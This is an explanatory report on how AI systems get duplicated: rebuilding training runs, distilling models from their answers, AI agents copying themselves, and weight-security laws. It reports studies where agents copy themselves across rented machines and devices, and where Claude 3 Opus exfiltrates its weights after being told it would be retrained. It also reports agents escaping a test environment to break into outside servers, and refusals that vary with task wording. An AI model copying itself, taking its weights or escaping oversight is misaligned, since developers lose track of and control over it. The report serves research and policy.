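The argument is much weaker for AI training. Training code is explicit knowledge by MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition, and they note that copying a computer program is much easier than writing one. Soviet engineers had to learn how to do what Fuchs had described, whereas a computer can carry out the instructions in training code immediately. A rebuilder with the first run's logs can also compare the training error at each stage with the original and quickly notice if something has gone wrong. Bomb builders had no comparable way to check their work as they went.

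Unwritten skill still matters for running a large cluster. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes how five organisations trained a model on 504 accelerators in 63 servers. At about 60 servers, access to stored data became a bottleneck, which the team could not have predicted from tests on two to four servers. Three servers accounted for more than half of the cases in which the team had to exclude a server from the run. A recipe from another cluster wouldn't include such facts, so engineers have to discover them on each new cluster.

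Software is taking over some of this work. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora* (2026) describes a system that starts with a few spare servers and swaps one in when another fails. The system also checks for servers that keep running but produce invalid numbers, which could corrupt the weights and every later checkpoint.

AI agents can do more of the rebuilding work, such as reading old logs, adapting code to new chips and testing possible fixes on small runs. Bought equipment can achieve less than expected, as it did in Iraq's nuclear programme. According to MacKenzie, Iraq acquired many of the machines it needed but lacked skilled people, and had not built a bomb by 1991. Unlike those machines, AI agents also supply some of the skill.

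But some faults appear only when the whole cluster is running, and a wrong guess about the cause wastes expensive cluster time, whether a person or an AI agent makes it. If the lost system was the best available, the developer would also have to rely on weaker agents.

An experienced team with the full recipe and a cluster like the original would probably lose days or weeks to missing know-how. The delay would be longer for a team that was new to large clusters or had to move the code to a different kind of chip.

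### How closely would the rebuilt system match the first?

Training involves chance. The weights start as random numbers, and the program shuffles the data before training. The small rounding differences that make exact copies answer differently also affect training, where every step builds on the last.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, measured the effect of the starting weights and the order of the data. They trained language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, ten times each. The code, the text collection and the settings stayed the same.

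Average scores on multiple-choice tests were very similar across the ten runs of each size, but the answers to individual questions were not. van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means two models always agree, and 0 means they agree no more often than by chance. By the end of training, the typical value was about 0.5. On questions with four equally common answers, chance agreement is 25%, so two models with a kappa of 0.5 would choose the same answer about 62% of the time.

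Two stronger models would agree more often because both would be right more often. K3, for example, scored 93.5% on the science questions that VESSL used. Two systems with that score must both be right on at least 87% of the questions. They could still differ on the rest, and in open-ended work such as writing or programming, where many answers are acceptable.

Two of the ten runs at the largest size had unusual scores, and only those two had loss spikes. A rebuilder could therefore be unlucky and have to repeat part of the run. The experiment is only a rough guide for powerful systems, because K3 has almost 7,000 times as many weights as the largest model tested. The experiment also did not cover post-training, which adds its own chance effects.

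A developer could in principle remove these differences by saving the random seeds, feeding the data in the same order and using the same chips. The K2-Horizon team gave two of its models exactly the same batches at every step. Rounding is harder to control, because fixed-order calculations like those of Thinking Machines are slower. The developer would also have to repeat every rollback at the same step.

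Judging by the K2-Horizon logs, runs can diverge quickly. Six restarts after the jump to 18 reached step 199,538. In five of them, the error shot up at that step or within the next four, but in the sixth it did not. Rounding is a likely reason for the difference.

### Would the first system's safety tests still count?

The first system's test results would be a useful guide to the rebuilt system's general abilities, since average scores vary little between runs. If the first system could help with a dangerous task, such as finding flaws in software, the developer should assume the rebuilt one can too. Any faults the first system picked up from its training data would probably return, because both systems learned from the same text.

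Rare failures, however, may differ between the first system and a rebuilt one. If the first system gave no harmful answer to 1,000 randomly chosen test questions, then by a standard statistical rule the developer can be 95% confident that it would fail on fewer than 3 in 1,000 questions of that kind. But this limit applies only to the weights that the developer tested. A rebuilt system might refuse most of the same requests and still respond badly to a few that the first one handled safely.

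van der Wal and colleagues found that measures of gender bias varied much more between runs than ordinary test scores did. They attributed this to unreliable tests, not to real differences between the models. If so, one good result on such a test says little even about the system that produced it.

Some safety tools would also need rebuilding. Developers can train a detector to recognise warning signs in a model's internal activity, but two training runs generally arrange that activity differently. A detector made for the first system would probably not work on the second without retraining.

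The developer can reuse the test questions and the programs that grade the answers. Rerunning the tests takes little time compared with months of training, so the developer has little reason to rely on the old results when releasing a rebuilt system.

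## Can a second system be made from the first one's answers?

Someone without the weights or the recipe can still collect the first system's answers and train a different model on them. This method, called distillation, can produce an imitation that comes close to the original on the tasks those answers cover. The imitation is usually weaker on other tasks and may lack the original's safeguards. The training can take less than a day, but it requires a capable model to start from.

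### How distillation works

The developer writes a large set of prompts, such as programming problems, and sends them to the stronger model, which researchers call the teacher. The developer throws out bad replies, for example by running the code to see if it works, and then trains its own model, the student, to predict the remaining replies token by token, much as in pre-training.

Distillation originally used more information than the teacher's answers. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, explains that the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities for the possible next tokens. Companies that sell access to a model don't normally reveal these probabilities. In Thinking Machines' test with Richard Feynman, for example, a student would get the teacher's answer, "Queens", but not the probability the teacher gave to "New York City".

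A distiller can also use the teacher as a grader. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria to provide rewards for reinforcement learning.

The answers take up little space. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that distilling DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, takes around 4 billion tokens of text. At four bytes per token, that is 16 GB, about a hundredth the size of K3's weights. Someone who kept these answers could train an imitation even after every copy of the original was gone. A cap on outgoing data, like the one Greenblatt proposed, wouldn't prevent this, because it has to let answers through.

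### How close does an imitation get?

DeepSeek trained several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on R1's answers. Epoch AI lists their scores on a mathematics competition (AIME), a set of mostly easier competition problems (MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA):

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
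| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Even the smallest student did well on MATH, but it got less than half of R1's score on the other two tests. Someone who looked only at MATH would greatly overestimate how much of R1's ability the students had picked up.

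Estimates of how much computing power distillation saves also depend on the test. An Epoch AI analysis found that students needed several times less pre-training to reach a given GPQA score, and at least hundreds of times less to reach a given MATH score. For broad ability, its author guesses, with low confidence, that distillation reduces the computing power needed by several times, but less than tenfold. The author would also be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same range of abilities.

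How much a student model gains depends on what it could do beforehand. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model scored under 1% on school-level mathematics problems. After training on reasoning written by GPT, Claude and Gemini models, it scored 52–55%. On the harder MATH problems it reached only 12–16%, little better than the 11% it scored after training on questions and final answers alone.

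A student model that already performs well may gain nothing. *DistillGuard* (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model that scored 68.4% on competition mathematics. After training on answers from a 14-billion-parameter model from the same family, it scored 67.8%. Training on answers with the reasoning removed lowered its score to 31.4%.

Developers therefore have a reason to hide their models' full reasoning from customers. Lambert thinks fear of distillation is probably why Google stopped showing Gemini's full reasoning. Hiding it gives only partial protection, since summaries of the reasoning still helped the student model in *The Distillation Game*.

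### Abilities that nobody sampled

A distiller can sample only some of what the teacher can do. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, tested how well the student model does on the rest. They used a 32-billion-parameter model to teach mathematics to an 8-billion-parameter one. On easier problems close to the training material, the student reached 99% of the teacher's score. On harder competition problems, it did about 4% worse than before distillation, even though the teacher was generally better at them.

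Wang and colleagues also trained students on pairs of skills, such as programming and reading long documents. On tasks that needed both skills, the students scored 18–24% below the best teacher. They had an advantage over most imitators, because they wrote their own attempts and learned from the teacher's probabilities for each token in them. But the losses on harder mathematics disappeared when the researchers combined a capable teacher with broader training problems, so a distiller who samples widely may avoid much of this weakness.

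K3 has a similar pattern of strengths and weaknesses. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that it scored close to leading American models on popular tests but far behind them in mathematics and in an independent British test of cyber skills. The Decoder suggests distillation could explain both gaps. Alternatively, Moonshot AI may have put less effort into those subjects.

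### What happens to the safeguards?

A distiller who wants mathematics answers has no reason to send prompts that the teacher would refuse, so the collected text may contain no refusals for the student to learn from. Training on this text can also make the student refuse less often than it did before. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that distillation on harmless instructions made models from several families more likely to comply with harmful requests.

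In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025), an imitation of a medical model gave unsafe answers to 43 of 50 harmful prompts, compared with 33 for the original and 23 for the base model the imitation was trained from. The original was poorly guarded, so the result is only a rough guide to how an imitation of a well-guarded model would behave.

None of these studies shows that an imitation must be unsafe. Its developer can train new safeguards into it, but somebody has to decide to do this and pay for it.

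An imitation could lose the first system's safeguards and still inherit some of its unwanted traits. *Imprinting* (2026) cites experiments on "subliminal learning", in which a student model picked up its teacher's preferences, or even its misaligned behaviour, from text about something else. This happened reliably mainly when both had the same base model. *Imprinting* examines how a teacher's behavioural tendencies can pass to students with different base models through ordinary tasks.

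### How much time does distillation save?

For a small model, the whole process can take less than a day. Each experiment in *DistillGuard* took about 15 hours on one GPU, including generating the answers, training the student and testing it.

The training is also short for a large model. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. By the rule of thumb for pre-training, teaching a model of K3's size with that much text takes:

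6 × 104 billion × 100 billion ≈ 6.2 × 10²² operations

This would take a little over four hours on 10,000 of the chips in the earlier examples, and less than two days on 1,000. Pre-training the student would take 56 days on 10,000 chips under the earlier assumptions, but an imitator can avoid that wait by starting from an open-weight model.

The student may also need reinforcement learning. Lambert points out that generating the student's own attempts uses most of the computing power at this stage, and that another model's answers can't replace those attempts. A developer at the AI company Zyphra argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that distilled answers give a model a useful start, but the large gains come from reinforcement learning. DeepSeek has shown that a model can learn to reason without distilled answers to start from, though less efficiently.

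No one has published a measurement of how many months distillation alone saves a leading developer. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, and that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. These gaps reflect everything the developers do, including their own research, so they don't measure how much longer catching up would take without distillation.

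### The accusations of 2026

In February, OpenAI told the House of Representatives' China committee in writing that it had seen signs that DeepSeek was still trying to distill American models, as Defense One (2026) reported. The same month, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

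Anthropic said it had high confidence in these attributions, which it based on account and network data that outsiders can't check. Lambert accepted the figures and considered DeepSeek's share negligible, but he estimated that the other two companies had collected 150–400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model's post-training meaningfully. For comparison, the developers of Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens to fine-tune it on example answers. Even so, Lambert doubted that distillation was crucial to the Chinese companies' post-training.

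In April, Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, wrote in a White House memo that foreign groups, mainly in China, were distilling American models on an industrial scale. He did not name any companies. According to Asia Times, he wrote that the resulting models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". He also wrote that distillation let their makers remove security protections, according to ASIS International.

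After Moonshot AI announced K3 in July, Kratsios accused it of distilling Claude Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers objected that there was no evidence for this (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in an interview that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had used OpenAI's models (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*). By the end of September, OpenAI was also accusing Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

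The NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA made the most detailed official accusation in a joint advisory on September 8. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and said distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), they also repeated the claim that Moonshot had used Claude Fable 5 to train K3.

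The agencies wrote that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, but SecureWorld notes that they presented no direct evidence of state direction. The agencies also linked DeepSeek's distillation to its V3 and R1 models, but their list of teacher models includes GPT-5 and Grok 4, which came out months after V3 and R1 were first released and so could have contributed only to later updates.

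### The replies

China's Commerce Ministry rejected the claims about K3 and argued that distillation is common in both countries, according to the translation in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the September advisory an attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies answered requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

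The ministry is right that the method is common. Anthropic acknowledges that leading developers routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. American companies also train on answers from Chinese models. MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reports that Thinking Machines fine-tuned its Inkling model partly on answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. However, K2.5's weights are public, while Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China and says the campaigns broke its terms of service.

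Critics also see a double standard. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that artists, authors and media organisations are suing American developers for training on their work without permission. These lawsuits weaken the developers' moral case, but they are irrelevant to whether the Chinese companies distilled Claude or how much doing so helped them.

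### Does an imitation count as a second copy?

An imitation has different weights from the first system, so a developer counting exact copies should leave it out, but someone worried about a dangerous ability should count any imitation that has it. If the first system can break into computer networks, an imitation trained on its cyber work may be able to do so too, perhaps less well and with fewer safeguards. Deleting the first system would not affect the imitation.

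Test scores on other subjects are a poor guide to whether the ability has carried over, as K3's weak cyber result suggests. The imitation needs its own tests, which should cover dangerous abilities its developer never tried to sample.

The first system's developer can make imitation harder by restricting who receives its answers. Epoch AI notes that a developer could keep its strongest models private or offer them only to selected customers, which would leave outsiders with few answers to train on. The developer would lose sales, and answers others had already collected would remain usable. The American agencies also suggested giving suspected distillers slightly worse answers without telling them, although wrongly suspected customers would get worse answers too.

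## Can an AI system make a working copy of itself?

An AI agent can do the copying that a person would otherwise do. In tests since 2025, agents have moved open-weight models to other machines and started them there, with no help after the first instruction. However, the researchers supplied the machines. No AI system is publicly known to have set up a copy of itself outside a test.

### What an unaided copy needs

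In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan, Dai and colleagues define self-replication as an AI system creating, by itself, a separate running copy with the same functions. The copy has to answer requests and keep working if the original stops, so copying the system's files is not enough.

The agent first needs its model's weights. An agent built on an open-weight model can download them, or may already be running on the machine that stores them. An agent built on Claude or GPT normally reaches its model over the internet and never has the weights. Pan and colleagues left such models out because a copy of the agent's program would still depend on the developer's server and stop when the developer switched it off.

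The agent also needs a machine with enough accelerator memory, which for K3 means a server with eight large-memory chips. It then has to install the serving software there, start the model, and connect the model to a second copy of the agent's program.

Keeping the copy running costs money. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) used models that fit on one or two accelerators. At the rental prices they give, a model with 27 billion weights costs $1–2 an hour to run, or $720–1,440 for 30 days. A model with 122 billion weights costs $5–8 an hour, or $3,600–5,760 for 30 days. An agent without a sponsor would have to earn this money or use someone's machine without permission.

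Air and colleagues distinguish a model's ability to copy itself from its tendency to do so. To test ability, researchers tell the model to copy itself and measure how often it succeeds. To test tendency, they give the model some other task and record whether it tries to copy itself. Most of the published experiments test ability.

### Testing the skills one by one

In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues), a set of 86 tasks in 20 groups. *RepliBench* tested five leading models on obtaining resources, getting weights out of a guarded system, setting up copies and keeping them running. The models could rent cloud computers and get weights past simple security, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to build copies that lasted.

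The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups, and on 9 when the tasks were at their hardest. The score was generous, because it gave the chance that at least one of ten attempts would succeed. An agent that succeeds in only 7% of its attempts would score:

1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 52%

Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that models' success rate on the institute's self-replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. In the results for the third quarter of 2025, the leading models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at setting up a copy and keeping access to its machine.

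A model that succeeds at separate tasks may still fail at the whole job. If copying itself took four independent steps and a model managed each one 60% of the time, it would complete all four only 13% of the time. UK AISI also used simulated payment companies and cloud providers where it could. It warns that even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a model could copy itself, or that it would try.

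In an easier set of tests, *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) gave eight models five tasks each, and the models completed 26 of the 40. But the hardest copying task was to move the agent's own program to a neighbouring test environment. Network traffic was limited to about 10 MB, so no model could have moved its weights. The tests also did not cover getting money or computing power.

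### Whole copies on a supplied machine

Pan and colleagues tested the complete process, but gave each agent a machine to copy itself to. They built 32 agents from different models and let each try ten times. Eleven made at least one working copy. Larger models succeeded more often, with the rate rising from 10% for a model with 14 billion weights to 70% for one with 123 billion. These rates are imprecise, since seven successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 90%.

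Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed evidence on systems released up to mid-2025. They rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" because Pan and colleagues' results and those of RepliBench pointed in opposite directions. The results are compatible, however, because RepliBench included finding and paying for hardware, which Pan and colleagues had already done for their agents.

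### Copies that make further copies

Air and colleagues at the AI safety group Palisade Research required the agent to gain access to the next machine too. They had set up these machines to be easy to get into.

In their longest demonstration, the researchers gave one instruction to Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion weights, running on a rented machine in Canada. The model copied itself to a machine in the United States. That copy made another in Finland, which made a third in India. The three copies took 2 hours 41 minutes in total, an average of 54 minutes each, and the last one was ready to continue when the researchers stopped it.

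That was one successful chain. A larger set of runs, each with a single machine to copy to, gives a better idea of how often the process works:

| Model | Released | Runs refused | Working copies in the other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 0 of 36 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 43 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4 of 40 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
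| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 of 50 | 0 of 47 (0%) |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 42 of 127 | 0 of 85 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 46 of 82 | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion weights | – | 77 of 124 | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion weights | – | 11 of 59 | 16 of 48 (33%) |

Excluding refusals makes sense when measuring ability. Across all runs, including refusals, Opus 4.6 succeeded about 73% of the time and GPT-5.4 15%. Refusals were an unreliable safeguard because they varied with how the researchers described the task.

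The Claude and GPT models could not reach their own weights, so they copied the larger Qwen model's weights (119 GB) instead. The 81% for Opus 4.6 therefore measures how well it can install a model that someone has given it, not whether it could obtain a copy of itself.

Most of Opus 4.6's improvement over Opus 4.5 came in the steps after the agent had entered the machine. Opus 4.5 got in every time and moved the weights in 32 of 37 runs. It started the serving software in 26 runs, but the transferred model answered in only 6. Opus 4.6 moved the weights in 35 of 36 runs and got answers in 29. Opus 4.5 mostly failed at the ordinary engineering of starting a model, which was much less of an obstacle for Opus 4.6 three months later.

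Longer chains were unreliable. The larger Qwen model succeeded in 19% of runs on the first machine, 9% on the second and 6% on the third, again leaving out refusals. With one attempt at each, the chance of completing all three would be:

0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06 ≈ 0.1%

The copies had the same weights as the original, so the fall in success rate probably came from differences between the machines rather than any loss of ability. A copy can also try again, and at a 6% success rate it would need about 17 attempts on average to make another copy.

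### Results from later in 2026

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), published in June, describes an agent released in an isolated test network. The agent's model ran on a single accelerator. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, gives success rates of about 80% for finding a weakness, 53% for using it and 88% for making the copy, or 37% for the whole sequence. The agent had ready-made tools for the copying step, which probably raised the 88% rate. Individual attempts often failed, but existing copies kept trying until one succeeded.

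In October, two Anthropic researchers asked whether a small model could spread across household devices, such as smart ovens and cheap Android TV boxes, without a data centre. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) found that models with up to 30 billion weights could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, and stronger models completed the process. The tests were simplified, and the researchers had removed some security steps, according to *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* (The Straits Times).

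A model with 9 billion weights got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Playtech's *Un AI scăpat de sub control are și el o problemă* reports that the researchers also ran one model across 15 TV boxes, which worked but was slow.

Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies to double over a period of days. If it doubled every three days, one copy would become about a thousand in a month, as long as the copies kept finding suitable devices. Extrapolating from the past rate of improvement in small models, they predicted that such models would match GLM-5.2 on these tests by the end of 2026. To spread in the real world, a model would also have to get past the security steps that the tests left out.

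### Would it work outside a test?

Security experts have criticised the Palisade experiment mainly for its easy conditions. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in testing companies' defences, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. He thought even a medium level of monitoring would make the outcome look far less scary. Air and colleagues acknowledge that they told the agent which machine to target and that real servers have more layers of defence. They think the main obstacle in practice would be finding a machine that is reachable, is poorly protected and has suitable accelerators.

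The size of the weights is another problem for the agent. O'Reilly argued that sending 100 GB through a company's network for every copy would be very conspicuous. K3's weights take up 1.56 TB, 13 times as much as the Qwen file. Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at a consultancy, said in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* that a system as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos currently needs too many resources to self-replicate.

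Air and colleagues reply that large transfers are routine at companies that run AI models, so one more might not stand out. Each of their copies took 30–60 minutes, whereas a 2024 report by the security company Mandiant found that the median intrusion went unnoticed for 10 days. But that median covers intrusions of all kinds, including many that moved far less data. A company should be able to notice a copy of K3 sooner, especially because the new copy would occupy an entire server that somebody paid for.

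Few machines that can hold K3 are unguarded. Renting one requires payment and sometimes proof of identity, which Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së* describes as remaining barriers for an agent without human help. Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American AI safety organisation, says in the same article that unauthorised copying may be more likely inside a system already built to run powerful models.

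The developer's own data centre would already have the chips and serving software, and perhaps the weights. An agent copying itself there would not have to pay for computing or send a huge file over the internet. For a model of K3's size or larger, this makes the data centre a more plausible place for an unauthorised copy than an outside server. Smaller models could run on many more machines.

The best reply to the critics is the speed of improvement. Claude's success rate went from 6% to 81% in nine months, and GPT's from zero to 33% in seven. The open-weight Qwen3.6-27B matched GPT-5.4 while running on a single accelerator. Given these figures, it is hard to argue that installing and starting a copy will stop a leading agent for long. They are weaker evidence about well-defended machines, which Air and colleagues didn't test. Because Claude already succeeds 81% of the time, their test also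 has little room left to measure further progress.

### Do AI systems try to copy themselves?

The UK institute reported in late 2025 that there was not yet evidence of models trying to self-replicate spontaneously, according to Transformer. Researchers have seen attempts when they gave models a reason and an opportunity. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers first trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to obey harmful requests. The model then copied out its weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training.

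Pan and colleagues also describe cases in which an agent working on an unrelated task came across plans to shut it down and copied itself before the shutdown. These results show that a model can copy itself without being instructed to. They don't measure how often this would happen in ordinary use, where a model seldom faces a threat to its existence while also having easy access to its weights.

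An incident in July 2026 makes the lack of spontaneous attempts less reassuring. OpenAI agents in a security test got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers, though nobody had told them to attack the company. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that some of them also copied private test data into a public dataset. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026), who helped build RepliBench, counts this as both breaking out and breaking in, but considers full escape still hypothetical.

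Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that a more capable group of such agents could take over the internet within 6–12 months. No published test comes close to the scale of this forecast. Air and colleagues point out that self-replication alone no longer triggers stricter safeguards under the two companies' current safety policies.

### Who decides to make the next copy?

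An AI system can't be duplicated faster by having it copy itself. An agent took 30–60 minutes to copy a 119 GB model to a new machine and start it, while NVIDIA started another instance of an 805 GB model in under two minutes on hardware it controlled. The owner of a large cluster can start thousands of instances at once, whereas an agent has to obtain each machine.

An owner normally decides how many copies to run and where, and pays for them. In the Palisade chain, people made that decision once, and the agents then made each further copy without human approval. Watkins thinks criminals using agents this way are the more realistic near-term danger. A criminal would still choose to release the first copy, but might not know or control how many followed.

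If an agent started copying itself without being told to, people would make none of the decisions involved. The developer could then not rely on its records to show how many copies existed or which machines they were on.

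## What do laws and company rules say about copying a dangerous system?

By late 2026, California and the European Union had laws on protecting the weights of the most powerful models, and New York's was due to take effect in January 2027. These laws leave much of the detail to developers. The California and New York laws require a developer to report stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury. None of the three laws limits how many copies an owner may run or forbids an AI system to copy itself, although the EU expects developers to assess the risk of self-copying.

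### Who should the weights be safe from?

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024), an American research organisation, proposed a common scale for answering this. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. They then defined five security levels by the attacks that each should usually stop:

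| Level | Attacks it should usually stop | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur or completely untargeted attacks | Hobbyist hackers |
| 2 | Professional attacks that take moderate effort or aim at no particular target | Individual professionals, or skilled groups with other priorities |
| 3 | Attacks by organised criminals or insiders | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
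| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | The same states, with a dedicated team and immense resources for one target |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. At level 2, a developer keeps the weights only on servers and monitors copies across its network. At level 3, even authorised staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. Level 4 adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave, like the upload caps Greenblatt proposed.

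RAND focused on weights because a thief who has them needs little else to run the model. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked permanently.

The levels are rough. RAND says its lists of measures are not a complete standard or a compliance regime. It also warns that estimates of state attackers' abilities are probably too low, because most of their operations never become public. A system that would probably withstand one attack may still fail after many.

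### Where the developers stand

Anthropic has published the most about its position. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced that Claude Opus 4 would be the first model released under the company's stricter standard, ASL-3. The security half of that standard requires strong protection against non-state attackers who try to steal weights. Anthropic admits a weakness against sophisticated insiders, so the standard is close to RAND's level 3 but does not fully match it. The company also admits a weakness against the most capable states, which rules out level 5. Outsiders can't check its claim that no other leading developer does better against either threat.

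Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, recommends RAND security levels based on what a model can do. It suggests level 2 for models that could help someone build a biological weapon, and level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research. These recommendations are for the whole industry, so they don't show which level Google has reached.

Anthropic also separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that the February 2026 version of its safety policy names RAND's level 4 and recommends that the industry guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive. Under earlier versions, Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic now argues some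 of those commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because a company that kept them alone might fall behind less careful rivals.

That argument has some merit, since slowing one developer does little good if a competitor builds an equally dangerous model with weaker security. But Mowshowitz points out that if safety requires the industry to meet level 4, then by Anthropic's own account, anything less from Anthropic is not enough.

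### Laws on protecting weights and reporting theft

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the framework has to describe how the company secures unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The law doesn't set a minimum level of security, so a company could in principle comply by describing weak protection and providing it.

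New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same wording. The governor signed a first version in December 2025 and an amended one in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are models that could cause harm on a very large scale. Thirteen independent experts wrote the *Code of Practice* (2025) to explain how a developer can comply. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must still obey the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed in 2025, and Meta refused. The EU's AI Office could begin enforcing the rules on August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency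 requirements* (2026).

| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | Since January 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| Duty on weights | Publish a plan for securing them and follow it | The same, with the plan in more detail | Adequate security; the code lists specific aims |
| When a developer must report a theft | If it results in death or bodily injury | The same | Under the code, even if nobody is hurt |
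| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 5 days |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The code is much more specific than the American duties. It asks signatories to keep an internal register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights, and to have systems that raise an alert if someone copies weights to a device the company doesn't manage. Signatories should also encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, and decrypt them only into temporary memory. A signatory may replace any of these measures with another that achieves the same aim.

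The code also specifies which attackers to defend against. It assumes an outside attacker has the equivalent of ten experienced professionals, several months and up to €1 million. Its insiders include AI models that try to remove their own weights. These assumptions put the code's minimum security near RAND's level 3. To protect against insiders, the code calls for background checks on people who could reach the weights and for isolated test environments that make it harder for a model to get out, according to ASIS International.

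Outsiders will have trouble telling whether signatories do all this. Signatories have to explain to the AI Office how their security compares with guidance such as RAND's, but the public gets at most a summary.

### When is a theft reportable?

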